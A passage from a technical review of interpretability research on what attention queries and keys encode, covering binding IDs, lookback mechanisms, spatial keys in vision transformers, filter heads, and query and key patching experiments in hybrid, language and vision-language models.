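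The recurrent layers also have queries, keys and values, and in the hybrids that Cheng and colleagues trained, each of these vectors mixes in the last few tokens. Near the position holding the answer, they removed the earlier tokens from one kind of vector at a time. In the 79-million-parameter model, on prompts that needed earlier context, removing them from the recurrent layers' queries lowered the margin by 3.46, from a starting value of 3.12. Removing them from the values changed it by only 0.11. The 318-million-parameter model gave similar results, though they tested only one trained copy of each model. A query in one layer can therefore help build the address that a later layer searches for, so the same information can serve in different roles in different comparisons.

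### Binding IDs

Language models can also connect items without relying on the words around them. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) used short passages that place Alice in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, then asked where one of them lives. The same phrase comes before each country. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model links each person to a country with a shared tag, called a binding ID. To answer a question about Bob, the model would find the country with the same tag as Bob.

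They hypothesized that the model attaches the tag by simple addition. If $f(a)$ represents a country $a$ and $b(k)$ is the tag of the $k$-th pair, the activation at the country's token is

$$\Gamma(a,k) = f(a) + b(k)$$

Averaging the difference between second and first countries over many passages cancels the particular countries and leaves $b(1) - b(0)$, counting the pairs from zero. Adding this difference to the first country and subtracting it from the second should swap their tags while leaving France as France and Thailand as Thailand.

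The experiment worked almost perfectly in LLaMA 30B. The accuracy figures below include a correction for answers that the model favors whatever the question.

| Tags exchanged | Accuracy, first person | Accuracy, second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| On the countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| On the people | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| On both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Swapping the tags of only the people or only the countries made the model pair each person with the wrong country, and swapping both sets restored the original pairs. When Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags with random vectors, accuracy stayed at 0.97 or higher. They also tested whether the tag was just the token's position, by altering the rotary encoding so that the two people, or the two countries, gradually moved past each other. If the model paired items by position, this should have reversed its answers, but they hardly changed.

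All the sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA models tested used binding IDs, and IDs from one task also worked in others. In one question-answering task, however, the model bound items differently.

It is less certain that the tags work through keys. Feng and Steinhardt changed the residual stream at a token in every layer, which changes both its keys and its values. The exchange shows that the tag determines which country the model finds, as an address would. But the model could also copy a tag to another position through a value and use it there, and there is evidence that this happens.

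### One reference, two copies

Prakash and colleagues followed such references from one token to another. Their stories have two characters, each of whom fills a container with a drink. Suppose that Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The model marks each character, object and drink as first or second in order of appearance, and Prakash and colleagues call these marks ordering IDs. The answer then takes two lookups, which they call lookbacks:

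1. The IDs for Carla and the cup, both "second", go to the token *coffee*, where they form an address. Copies of the same IDs go to the final token, where they form a pointer. The pointer matches the address, and the model retrieves the ID of the drink, which is also "second".
2. This retrieved ID becomes a new pointer at the final token. It matches the same ID at *coffee*, and the model retrieves the word itself.

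The model retrieves the drink's ID as content in step 1 and uses it as an address to find the word in step 2. The same information can therefore pass through a value in one layer and a key in a later one.

Prakash and colleagues tested this account on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, with 80 stories per experiment, and repeated the work on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. To test the address, they used a donor story with the two sentences in the opposite order. They replaced the activations at *beer* and *coffee* with those at the same words in the donor story. This gave each drink the other's IDs without changing the words, and in layers 33 to 38 it changed the model's answer from coffee to beer.

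To test the pointer in step 2, they took the final-token activation from a story in which the correct drink came first and was tea, and patched it into a story in which the first drink was beer. The answer should become tea if the activation contained the word, and beer if it contained only the reference "first". Patching in layers 34 to 52 gave beer, and patching after layer 56 gave tea. The model therefore seems to replace the reference with the word somewhere between layers 52 and 56. As in the crossed design, neither story would produce the answer "beer" without the patch.

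Both copies, the address and the pointer, come from the same tokens, which introduce the characters and objects. Prakash and colleagues swapped the IDs at these tokens in layers 20 to 34. When the model ran normally after the swap, both the address and the pointer changed, so the two still matched and the answer stayed the same. When the researchers held the drinks' activations fixed, only the pointer changed, and the model gave the other drink.

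This limits how separate the key and the query can be. In these stories, both hold copies of the same IDs, so they carry the same kind of information. The copies differ in where they are and what is next to them. The address is beside the drink, while the pointer is where the model needs the answer. An experimenter can change one without the other, but only after the model has made the copies. Prakash and colleagues point out that induction heads are different. In *Anna Oslo … Anna*, the query gets *Anna* from the second occurrence of the word and the key gets it from the first, so the model doesn't have to copy one reference to both places.

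A further experiment suggests what happens when the copies disagree. Some stories include a sentence stating whether one character can observe the other. Prakash and colleagues patched activations from a story in which the character could observe the other into one in which the character couldn't. Patching only that sentence changed the answer in layers 10 to 23, and patching only the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. Between those ranges, only patching both places together changed it. Their explanation is that the model had already made the two copies but had not yet compared them, so either patch alone left an address and a pointer that didn't match. This is plausible, though the joint patch would also work if the model had divided the information between the two places in some other way.

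These patches all replaced residual streams or parts of them, so they can't separate the address at *beer* from the ID stored with it. Prakash and colleagues infer the roles from where the information is and when it has an effect.

Order of appearance is also not always enough to locate an item. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) studied nine models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on ten binding tasks. Retrieval by order worked well for items near the beginning or end of the context but became diffuse and unreliable in the middle. The models supplemented it with a lexical mechanism, which finds an item through the word it is paired with, and a reflexive mechanism, which points directly to the item. The main experiments on binding IDs and lookbacks used only two pairs or two characters, so every item was either first or last. Those experiments may therefore overstate how reliable order-based addresses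 are in longer texts.

### Location in the keys of a vision transformer

*Objects as Addresses* describes in detail how keys in a vision transformer can expose each patch's position in the image, and how queries use that position. Most of the analysis concerns one head in layer 10 of DINOv2, a model trained without labels. This head was the best in the model at telling apart objects of the same category.

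Patches on the same object tend to attend to the same region, even when they look different. The researchers tested whether the average location each patch attends to shows if two different body parts, such as a head and a torso, belong to the same person. This measure scored .935, where .5 is chance, while similarity between the patches' residual streams scored .651. When the researchers pasted two identical copies of a zebra into an image, the attention head attended to a different region for each copy. Moving one copy shifted its region by 4.68 patches on average and the other copy's region by 0.98.

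To find out how the keys support this, they took 102 images and averaged the keys at each place on a grid of 14 by 14 patches. Averaging removes most of what is specific to one image and keeps what recurs at each location. They then fitted the average key as a function of row $r$ and column $c$:

$$\bar{k}(r,c) \approx u_0 + u_1 r + u_2 c + u_3 r^2 + u_4 c^2 + u_5 rc$$

Each $u$ is a vector of 64 numbers, the length of a key in this head. This quadratic function captured 91% of the variation in the average key across the grid, compared with 67% for a function with only the linear terms.

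The squared terms matter because of what a query can do with them. Consider a single row of patches, and suppose that the key at column $c$ is just the number $c$. A query $\alpha$ gives the score $\alpha c$, which is always highest at one edge of the image. If the key is $(c, c^2)$ instead, the query $(\alpha, -\beta)$, with $\beta$ positive, gives

$$\alpha c - \beta c^2 = -\beta\left(c - \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}\right)^2 + \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

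This score is highest at $c = \alpha/2\beta$, which can be anywhere in the row, and the softmax turns it into a bell-shaped peak of attention. The peak is at column 2 with the query (4, −1) and at column 4 with (8, −1). The keys are the same in both cases, so the query alone determines the region.

In the actual head, the constant vector $u_0$ adds the same amount to every score, so it cancels in the softmax. The query therefore acts on the spatial pattern through its dot products with the other five vectors, and these five numbers make up the spatial request. The researchers used this request to compute where each patch would attend if the keys contained only the spatial pattern. Across 215 images, this prediction explained 62% of the variation in where the patches attended. Much of the rest comes from what the keys hold about the particular image, which the average leaves out.

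The average key is the same for every image, so it can't distinguish one zebra from another. In this calculation, only the queries separate the two zebras. The keys act more like a coordinate system, and the patches of one zebra have queries that select the same part of that system.

The paper tests this by editing queries. In each of the 215 images, the researchers chose a patch on one person, A, and a patch on another, B. They gave A's patch the spatial request of B's patch, using the smallest change to the query that would do so. They measured the attention on B minus the attention on A, which runs from −1 to +1:

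| Change to the query | Attention on B minus attention on A |
|---|---|
| None | −0.50 |
| Request from the patch on B | +0.22 |
| Random change of the same size that leaves the request alone | −0.49 |
| Request from a different patch on A | −0.41 |

The region that the patch attended to moved by 3.68 patches on average, close to the predicted 3.81, compared with only 0.40 after the random changes. The prediction explained 82% of the variation in the movement without being fitted to the results. Smaller edits had smaller effects, as expected if the request steers attention continuously. Half the change brought the measure to −0.21, and three quarters brought it to +0.03.

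The evidence about keys is less direct than the evidence about queries because the researchers never edited a key. Changing a query also changes its dot product with the image-specific part of each key, so the spatial pattern may not be the only cause of the edit's effect. The pattern itself may include some content, because certain things tend to appear in certain parts of photographs. A head with a neat spatial pattern also isn't necessarily good at separating objects. Across DINOv2's 144 heads, the quality of the quadratic fit correlated with that ability at .38, but at only .06 when comparing heads within the same layer.

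The linear terms alone separated objects almost as well as the full function, scoring .871 compared with .872. But adding the squared terms improved predictions of how far attention would move after an edit, raising the explained variation from 65% to 82%.

The researchers repeated the analysis in seven other vision transformers of the same size. Exchanging the requests reversed the head's preference in six of them and in a larger version of DINOv2. The exception was a model trained on labeled images, where the measure moved only from −0.15 to −0.06. However, the selection rule picked the head tested in that model in only 8% of random divisions of the data. In the head it picked most often, the exchange reversed the preference, from −0.37 to +0.10.

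In SigLIP, which was trained on images paired with text, the preference reversed, but the prediction of where attention would move failed. A single patch took about a third of the attention regardless of the query. When the researchers left out the two most attended patches in each image, the prediction explained 65% of the movement.

The exchange in DINOv2's layer 10 also had little effect on later layers. The selected heads in layers 11 and 12 shifted slightly toward B but still attended more to A. The query controls where one head attends, but doesn't change which person the rest of the model associates with the patch.

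When a head has to retrieve something the query position doesn't yet have, its keys often encode context or location, such as a place in an image, the order in a story, or the word before *Oslo*. The token itself doesn't contain this information, so an earlier layer or a position encoding has to add it. The query position can hold a matching reference before the head retrieves the token. A key that encoded only *Oslo* wouldn't help a head that has yet to retrieve *Oslo*. Keys can encode their own token when the query position already has that token, as in the circuit where the second *Anna* first attends to the earlier *Anna*.

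## What do queries encode about what is being sought?

Wang and colleagues' study of GPT-2 small was an early attempt to trace the content of a query in detail. In their typical test sentence, Mary and John go to a shop, then John, named a second time, hands a drink to someone. On sentences like this, the model rated *Mary* as more likely than *John* to be the next word 99.3% of the time, and the heads that copy the name to the output gave *Mary* 0.59 of their attention on average. Wang and colleagues found four earlier heads that feed the copying heads' queries, then examined what those four contribute.

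### A query that steers attention away from a name

Patching the contributions of all four heads at once made the copying heads attend more to the first *John* and less to *Mary*. The four heads therefore seem to work by ruling out *John* rather than by identifying *Mary*. This fits a simple method for the task, which is to find all the names, drop any that occurs twice and output the one that remains.

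The information reaches the query in three steps:

1. At the second *John*, two heads attend to the first *John* and two others attend to the token just after it. All four add information about where the first *John* is.
2. At the final token, the four heads that Wang and colleagues had already identified attend mainly to the second *John* and copy this information.
3. The information enters the copying heads' queries and reduces their attention to *John*.

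The heads in step 2 send two signals. The token signal contains the name *John* and steers the copying heads away from any occurrence of it. The position signal contains the place of the first *John* and steers them away from that place, whatever name is there. Wang and colleagues separated the signals by building sentences that reversed one and kept the other. Both signals affected attention, but position had the larger effect. Together they accounted for the whole average difference in attention between *Mary* and the first *John*.

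The position signal comes from the heads in step 1. Replacing their outputs with those from sentences with an altered position signal lowered the model's preference for *Mary* at least 88% as much as patching the step 2 heads did. When the sentences differed only in which name was repeated, the figure was less than 8%. A key can match this signal without help from earlier heads because GPT-2 small adds a position embedding to every token before the first layer.

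This account predicts that the model will make more errors when both names occur twice. Adding a sentence such as *Mary had a good day* raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%, while the rate was 0.4% when the added sentence repeated *John* instead. This only weakly supports the details of the circuit, because the step 2 heads also attend to the repeated *Mary*, a behavior the original analysis did not cover.

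### Conditions that transfer to another list

A query can encode a position in one particular text, but it can also encode a condition that applies to any text, such as "is a fruit". Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) studied such queries in ordinary transformers, mainly Llama-70B, in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*. A typical prompt contains a list, such as bus, peach, scooter, phone and pen, followed by a request to find the fruit.

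In their main experiment, the donor prompt asks for a fruit. The recipient prompt asks for a vehicle from a different list, which also contains a fruit. They copied the donor's queries at the end of the prompt into selected heads of the recipient run. If the queries encode the condition of being a fruit, the model should choose the fruit in the recipient's list, which doesn't appear in the donor prompt and doesn't answer the recipient's question.

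Patching one head was often too weak to change the answer, so the researchers used 1,024 examples to learn which heads to patch together, with a penalty for each extra head. This selected 79 heads, fewer than 2% of the total, mostly in the middle layers. On 512 test examples, patching the queries of these "filter heads" made the predicted item the model's first choice from the list in 86.3% of cases. Patching 79 random heads never did. In three smaller models, the method succeeded in between 82% and 86% of cases.

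The query can hold the general condition "is a fruit" even when there is no answer to copy. If the donor's answer was *plum*, a query containing only *plum* might also make the model choose *apple* over *watch*, because *plum* resembles *apple* more. To test this explanation, Sen Sharma and colleagues used donor prompts that asked for a fruit but had none in the list. The patch still worked in 80% of cases.

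The queries also carried some unwanted information. In some failures, the model chose the item at the same place in the list as the donor's answer. This is likely because the filter heads span many layers, so later ones receive results from earlier ones, as with some of the heads that Gandikota and colleagues patched. Averaging the donor's queries over prompts with the answer in different places raised the success rate by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the 86.3% figure includes this correction.

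Two conditions can also be combined by adding their queries. When Sen Sharma and colleagues patched in the sum of a query for fruit and a query for vehicles, the model chose the only item that was one or the other in 65% of cases. The score formula explains why this can work:

$$(q_{\text{fruit}} + q_{\text{vehicle}}) \cdot k_j = q_{\text{fruit}} \cdot k_j + q_{\text{vehicle}} \cdot k_j$$

A key that matches either query well gets a high score. This only approximates an "or", since an item that meets both conditions would score higher than an item that meets only one.

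The next table gives success rates for other conditions, using heads selected only on types of object.

| Condition | Llama-70B | Gemma-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Type of object | 0.863 | 0.824 |
| A person's profession | 0.836 | 0.770 |
| A person's nationality | 0.504 | 0.305 |
| The country of a landmark | 0.576 | 0.410 |
| Rhymes with a given word | 0.041 | 0.018 |

The queries may still encode the condition for nationality and landmarks, despite the lower figures. A query for "is from China" can select Jet Li only if the key at his name holds something about his nationality. In Llama-70B, starting the prompt with an instruction to recall the people's nationalities raised success from 0.504 to 0.625, and a similar instruction for landmarks raised it from 0.576 to 0.670. This suggests that the keys had lacked some of the needed information, though the instruction may also have changed the queries.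 The model may use other heads for rhymes, since the tested heads were selected using only conditions about meaning.

The condition encoded in a query depends little on the prompt's language or list format. In Gemma-27B, queries transferred between prompts in English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Thai with success rates of 76% to 85%, and between single-line and bulleted lists at 81% to 83%. But when both prompts put the question before the list, success fell to 5.5%, because the model then relies more on marking matching items as it reads them.

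Transfer between tasks was less consistent. Heads found on one selection task, such as naming the only fruit, usually worked on others, such as naming the first fruit. However, queries from prompts asking for the first or last match transferred poorly to other tasks, which suggests that they mix the condition with instructions for using the result. Heads found on selection tasks also failed to transfer a condition in counting tasks.

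Sen Sharma and colleagues then restricted the filter heads so that the final token could read only the marker at the start of the text. Accuracy on finding the one matching item fell from 100% to 22.5%, but accuracy fell only to 89.8% on counting matches and to 98.6% on checking for a match. The model therefore needs the filter heads to select items, but it can do most of the counting and checking without them.

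### Building the request in a hybrid model

The filter experiments show what a query can hold, but not how the request reaches the final token. Zeng and colleagues traced this step in hybrid models, using their dictionary task with eight entries per prompt. When they cut off Qwen3.5-9B after different layers, it picked the right value no more often than chance until the layers they kept included attention layer 19, which comes just after the linear-attention layers of the Address block.

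They ran the model with and without this block, then recomputed the attention in layer 19 with the query from one run and the keys from the other. They measured selectivity, the log attention on the requested entry minus the average log attention on the other entries.

| Query computed | Keys computed | Selectivity | Requested entry gets most attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the block | With the block | 5.45 | Always |
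| Without the block | With the block | 1.36 | In about half of prompts |
| With the block | Without the block | 4.80 | Always |

With natural logarithms, a selectivity of 5.45 means that the requested entry gets about 230 times as much attention as a typical other entry. Computing the query without the block reduces this to about 4 times, while computing the keys without it leaves about 120 times. Logarithms are useful here because the softmax denominator cancels when one position is compared with another:

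$$\log A_{ij} - \log A_{im} = s_{ij} - s_{im}$$

Selectivity can therefore register a change in scores even when the attention weights are saturated.

The causal mask prevents information about the request from reaching the dictionary's keys, but the block could still have helped build the addresses in those keys, as recurrent layers did in some of the hybrids that Cheng and colleagues studied. The small fall to 4.80 shows that it contributed little to them here.

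The prompt ends with *The value of mango is* and a formatting mark, so the final token doesn't identify the requested entry. To find where the Address block gets this information, Zeng and colleagues ran a donor and a recipient prompt up to the second-last token, then copied the block's recurrent state, its running summary of the earlier text, from the donor to the recipient. When the recipient then processed its own final token, the model gave the donor's answer in 99% of cases. Copying the state of the first block or of the block just before the Address block had no effect. Giving the Address block the donor's input at the final token while keeping the recipient's state also had no effect. The Address block therefore holds the request in its state and uses it to build the output from which layer 19 forms its query.

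The request can also be transferred between models with different recurrent designs. Zeng and colleagues fitted a linear map from the activations of Qwen3.5-9B to those of Granite4.0-7B. Copying the Address block's output into Granite through this map made Granite answer the donor's question in 99% of cases.

They also replaced Granite's two Address blocks with Qwen's one. Accuracy was 94%, compared with 0% when they removed Granite's blocks without replacing them and 18% when they switched off the linear attention inside the Qwen block. The reverse replacement worked much less well. When they stopped the Qwen model after layer 19, accuracy was 75% with its own block, 46% with the Granite blocks and 35% with no block. A linear map can therefore connect the two models' requests on this task, but their blocks are not fully interchangeable.

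### Why removal and transplant answer different questions

Transplanting the Address block's output redirected Qwen3.5-9B almost as reliably in two other prompt formats (97% and 98%) as in the main one. Removing the block left accuracy on the main format at 1.00, but layer 19's attention to the requested entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06, and the right value's lead over an alternative fell from 23.8 to 11.6 logits. The model still answered correctly because later attention layers could retrieve the answer.

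Removal tests whether the model can do the task without a component. A transplant tests whether the component's output determines which answer the model gives. A component can pass either test and fail the other, as a comparison with the model's first linear-attention block shows:

| Block | Accuracy after removal | Donor's answer after transplant |
|---|---|---|
| First block | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Address block | 1.00 | 0.99 |

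The first block preserves each token's identity, which the model needs to match anything. But it doesn't specify which entry to retrieve, and a linear map applied to each token separately can replace it with no loss of accuracy on this task.

The Address block determines which entry the model selects, but Zeng and colleagues found that later linear-attention blocks also carry a weaker signal about which entry the question names. This signal is enough to select the right entry when the Address block is removed, but not when the block's output is replaced with its output from a prompt about a different entry. For example, suppose the Address block adds 10 to the score of *mango* and the later blocks add 3. Without the Address block, *mango* still leads by 3. If the block's output comes from a prompt about *cherry* instead, *cherry* gets 10 and *mango* gets 3, so the model selects *cherry*.

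GPT-2 small has a similar backup. When Wang and colleagues removed all the heads that normally copy the name, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They suggest this backup may come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. In either model, measuring a component's role by removing it would underestimate what it does in normal operation.

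The amount of backup varies widely across the Qwen3.5 family. These figures are averages over three prompt formats, so the 9B model's figure is below the 1.00 it reached on the main format.

| Qwen3.5 model | Accuracy after removal | Donor's answer after transplant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| 2B | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| 4B | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| 9B | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 27B | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 35B-A3B | 0.34 | 0.75 |

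In the two largest models, no single block can redirect the answer, so the figures are for several blocks transplanted together. Each block affects the queries of different attention layers. Granite4.0-7B also has two such layers. Transplanting only its first Address block moved the first layer's attention to the donor's entry but changed the answer in only 3% of cases on the main format. The second layer still had the recipient's query. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't show that a transplant failed to change what a head reads.

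The donor and recipient in these transplants share the same dictionary, so the answer would be the same whether the Address block passes on the requested word (*mango*), its row ("the fourth entry") or its value (*wood*). It is probably not passing on the value, because the model performs at chance before layer 19 and the transplant moves that layer's attention to the donor's entry. But these experiments can't show whether it passes on the word or the row.

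### A name, a row or an answer

Kale and colleagues separated all three possibilities with a crossed version of their two-step problems. The donor asks about the ball, which again belongs to Alice, and the fact in row 14 puts her in the office. The recipient asks about a pen and has different facts. They copied the residual stream at the donor's final token into the same layer of the recipient, where the possibilities lead to different places:

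| What the copied state carries | Fact in the recipient | Place it favors |
|---|---|---|
| The computed name, Alice | Alice is in the garden | Garden |
| The row of the donor's fact | Row 14 puts Bob in the kitchen | Kitchen |
| The donor's answer | None needed | Office |
| None of these | Carol is in the hall | Hall |

The recipient gives no location for the ball's owner, so the word *ball* alone can't lead to an answer. Most of the actual prompts used letter codes and numbers instead of people and places. The researchers varied the name and the row independently across 200 generated stories.

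They measured the name effect as the change in the logit of *garden* minus the change in the logit of *hall*, and the row effect the same way, with *kitchen* in place of *garden*. Subtracting the change for *hall* removes any rise or fall shared by all the places.

| Model | Name effect | Row effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H (hybrid) | 1.13 | 0.36 |
| Granite-H (hybrid) | 1.07 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (ordinary transformer) | 0.86 | 0.87 |

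In Nemotron-H, the copied state multiplied the odds of *garden* against *hall* by about 3.1 and the odds of *kitchen* against *hall* by about 1.4. The name therefore had the larger effect in the hybrids, but the row also had some.

Kale and colleagues found further support for this by replacing the donor's state with one from another donor that shared only the name, only the row or only the answer. In Nemotron-H, sharing only the name multiplied the odds of the name's place against the other candidates by 3.42, while sharing only the row or only the answer lowered them.

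However, the name often did not determine the final answer. In a test that put the name and the row in conflict, the name's place ranked first among seven candidates in 39% of cases in Nemotron-H and 35% in Granite-H, against 14% by chance for both. These rates are much lower than those for filter heads or Address blocks, though the task is harder and the patch has to compete with the recipient's own facts.

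This evidence about queries is indirect because the patch replaced the whole state at the final token, not just the query. In further experiments on Nemotron-H, changing the outputs of just eight heads in one attention layer reproduced almost all of the name effect, and holding all the layer's heads at their normal outputs removed it. Giving the heads their outputs from the donor run also removed most of the effect, so the heads must have used the recipient's facts.

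The patch changed only the final token, so the keys and values of those facts stayed the same. The final token's own value could not have supplied *garden*, because only the recipient's facts put Alice there. The name therefore most likely led to *garden* through the query, though nobody patched the query alone.

The name effect was largest just before the attention layer that contributed most to turning the name into an answer. In Nemotron-H, this was layer 40, the last attention layer, and the effect disappeared after it. Across twelve models, a probe could still recover the name from the residual stream after the corresponding layer in 62% to 86% of cases, compared with one third by chance. The final token can therefore still hold the name after the name has lost most or all of its influence on the answer.

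In some hybrids, recurrent layers can still use the name after the last attention layer. The recurrent layers in Nemotron-H store values from earlier tokens and retrieve them by a similar match:

$$y_t = \sum_{s \le t} \lambda_{ts}\,(C_t \cdot B_s)\, x_s$$

Here $B_s$ acts as a key, $C_t$ as a query and $x_s$ as a value, while $\lambda_{ts}$ reduces the influence of older tokens, and there is no softmax. Kale and colleagues kept the query fixed and replaced the stored memory with one in which Alice and Bob had swapped places. In Nemotron-H, the swap multiplied the odds of Alice's new place over her old one by 2.7. Three other hybrids showed smaller effects, and three showed none. When the name and the row led to different places, the name influenced the answer more than the row did.

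### What hybrids can show about ordinary transformers

The attention layers in a hybrid compare queries with keys in the same way as those in an ordinary transformer. The results from Zeng and colleagues are therefore good evidence that attention can use a request held at the final token. They don't show how an ordinary transformer puts the request there, because the study tested only hybrids, in which it found that linear attention builds the query. An ordinary transformer has no recurrent state, so earlier attention heads have to bring the information from other tokens, as they do in GPT-2 small.

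An ordinary transformer may also spread the step from name to answer over more attention layers. Kale and colleagues estimated that about two attention layers share this step in hybrids that alternate attention and recurrent layers, compared with about three to eight in models with attention in every layer. Patching the query in a single layer could therefore have less effect in an ordinary transformer, even if its queries carry the same request.

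The balance between name and row also differs among ordinary transformers. In the main version of the task, the name dominated in Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the two were about equal in Qwen2.5-7B, and the row dominated in Qwen2.5-14B. These models differ in training as well as design, so the comparison can't explain why the balance differs. Kale and colleagues experimented on individual heads only in hybrids. For the five ordinary transformers, there is only the whole-state patch, which shows what the final token carries but doesn't isolate the query.

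## What happens when both sides are changed in the same heads?

If attention works as a lookup, changing both the queries and the keys should make a head attend to the position where the new query and new keys match, even if neither change alone would. Gandikota and colleagues tested this in a vision-language model by replacing whole queries and keys. Oh and Demberg tested it in four language models by shifting queries and keys along estimated directions. The prediction held in the vision-language model, but it held clearly in only one of the four language models.

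### Replacing queries and keys in an image task

In Gandikota and colleagues' image task, the model must identify the letter inside a named shape. The donor's and recipient's prompts differ only in the shape's name, and all the patches in the table below are applied at that word.

The recipient's panels again show a star (A), a heart (B), a circle (C) and a square (E), and its question is about the star. In the donor, the star is in the third panel and the heart is in the fourth, and the question is about the heart.

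| Taken from the donor | Panel the patch should select | Predicted answer | Cases with that answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries of 8 heads | The recipient's heart | B | 81.0% |
| Image keys of 8 heads | Where the donor's star was | C | 83.1% |
| Queries and image keys of 10 heads | Where the donor's heart was | E | 95.0% |
| Image values of 16 heads | The recipient's star, as before | A | 95.4% |

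The third row is hard to explain as the sum of the two patches' effects, because a sum would split attention between the panels that each patch favors on its own.

However, much of this result follows from the algebra. A head with the donor's query and image keys has the donor's scores over the whole image, whatever those vectors contain. The joint patch would therefore succeed even if each vector held an inseparable mixture of request and layout, as long as these heads determine the location, and the 95.0% shows that they do. The evidence for separate roles comes from the first two rows.

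Six heads appear in both the query set and the key set, which have eight heads each. The joint patch therefore changes ten heads, and some of its advantage over the single patches could come from the two extra heads. In an earlier version of the experiment, with comic drawings in the panels, the two sets shared seven of eight heads. The query patch worked in 97.5% of cases and the key patch in 90.0%. The requests and the addresses are therefore probably not in separate groups of heads.

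The values have no effect on the answer because these heads pass on a code for where the answer is, not the letter. The two images have their shapes at the same points within the panels, so the donor's values at the selected panel carry the same location. Other heads read the letter later, at the colon where the answer begins. The model also has other routes to the answer. When Gandikota and colleagues stopped the ten heads from attending to the image, the model still answered correctly in 85.3% of cases.

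### What the queries and keys can be matched on

The shape's name in the question determines what these queries select. Replacing the first feed-forward layer's output at that word made the model answer the donor's question in 98.3% of cases, while replacing any other feed-forward layer's output did so in no more than 6.1%. Patching the same heads also worked, without a new search for heads, when the question named a color or a drawn object such as a cat. With colors, the query patch succeeded in 98.9% of cases and the key patch in 99.8%.

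A request can also be spread over two words, as in "the red star". Replacing the queries at the color word alone made the model choose the item with the donor's color and the recipient's shape in 78.6% of cases. Replacing them at the shape word alone changed only the shape in 85.9% of cases.

The keys also support more than one kind of lookup. When several panels match, the model writes a list of letters and has to keep track of its place in the strip. It does this by finding the panel of the letter it has just written, using 16 heads that largely overlap with the ten above. Gandikota and colleagues gave these heads the image keys from a strip in which that letter was one panel further to the right, and left their queries unchanged. In 84.2% of cases, the model then skipped the panel it should have read next. The image comes before the question, so its keys are the same for both lookups,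 and the query determines whether the heads find a panel by its shape or by its letter.

A later group of 32 heads, which read the letter at the colon, shows why a key patch that has no effect can be misleading. Replacing their queries moved the answer to the donor's location in 74.0% of cases, but replacing their image keys left it unchanged in 93.2%. These heads find a panel by its location, and the panels are in the same locations in both images, so the donor's keys encoded the same locations as the recipient's.

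The keys of these heads do carry other information, but its effect appeared only when both queries and keys were changed. In the list task, Gandikota and colleagues used donor queries to direct the heads to a panel with the wrong shape, and the model gave that panel's letter in 22.4% of cases. When they also gave the heads the donor's keys for that panel, which had the right shape in the donor, the model gave that letter in 85.1% of cases.

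### How far the image result extends

Gandikota and colleagues repeated the experiment on three other sizes of Qwen3-VL, searching for the heads again in each. The figures are the percentages of cases in which the model gave the predicted answer.

| Taken from the donor | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 37.5 | 59.0 | 81.0 | 82.0 |
| Image keys | 71.0 | 82.0 | 83.1 | 94.0 |
| Both | 84.0 | 96.0 | 95.0 | 99.0 |

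The key patch and the joint patch work at every size, but the query patch is much weaker in the two smaller models. The joint patch shows that the chosen heads in those models control the location, so a poor choice of heads is unlikely to explain the weak query patch. The smaller models' queries may mix the request with a location already worked out, as some queries do in the 8B model, but the success rates alone can't confirm this.

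The wording of the prompt also matters. When two more sentences followed the name of the shape, the joint patch at that word succeeded in only 55.0% of cases. Patching the same heads at the later words too raised this to 91.0%, so these heads still did the matching, but partly at later tokens.

The key patch's failure in the list task has no such clear explanation. Patching the keys at the shape's name moved the first answer in only 9.9% of cases, and patching 128 heads selected by a new search moved it in only 10.8%. The model can also find the matching panels at the colon, which would weaken any patch at the shape's name. But replacing the outputs of the 16 heads at the shape's name worked in 53.4% of cases, so this second route can't fully explain the failure.

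Gandikota and colleagues tested queries and keys separately only in Qwen3-VL. In models from other families, they replaced whole residual streams. Doing this at the colon moved the location in 65.5% to 84.0% of cases in three of those models, but in only 30.5% in Gemma 3 12B and 38.5% in Idefics3 8B, which is built on Llama 3. Choosing a panel at random would give 25%.

### Shifting binding IDs in a box task

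Oh and Demberg argue that when two boxes swap their contents, the model leaves the original binding IDs in place and applies the swap only when it retrieves the answer. In their example, Box R starts with the rabbit and has ID 0, while Box S starts with the sock and has ID 1. After the swap, a question about Box R should produce a query for ID 1, which retrieves the sock from its first mention in the text.

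To test this, they estimated how each ID appears in the queries and keys of selected heads. For a given head, $\mu^Q(k)$ is the average query at the final colon over prompts whose answer has ID $k$. The average key $\mu^K(k)$ covers the box and object tokens that carry ID $k$. The averages came from 100 prompts with random boxes and objects, so that the particular words would cancel out. To change a request from ID $i$ to ID $j$, they shifted the query:

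$$q \leftarrow q + \mu^Q(j) - \mu^Q(i)$$

The key-side intervention added $\mu^K(j) - \mu^K(i)$ to the keys at positions with ID $i$ and subtracted it from the keys at positions with ID $j$, which swaps the two addresses.

Write $M_k$ for the attention from the colon to the box and object tokens with ID $k$. The attention shift is the change in the log ratio between the two IDs:

$$\Delta R = \left[\log \frac{M_j}{M_i}\right]_{\text{after}} - \left[\log \frac{M_j}{M_i}\right]_{\text{before}}$$

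They also measured the answer shift, which is the change in the logit of the object with ID $j$ minus the change in the logit of the object with ID $i$. The results for Gemma 2 9B are averages over 300 examples.

| Change | Attention shift | Answer shift | Most attended ID changes from $i$ to $j$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 2.66 | 4.25 | 47% |
| Keys of boxes and objects | 2.08 | 3.51 | 31% |
| Keys of boxes only | 1.92 | 0.04 | 42% |
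| Keys of objects only | 2.25 | 4.35 | 35% |
| Query, and keys of boxes and objects | −0.12 | 1.57 | 12% |
| Random direction of the same length | −0.28 | 0.48 | 6% |

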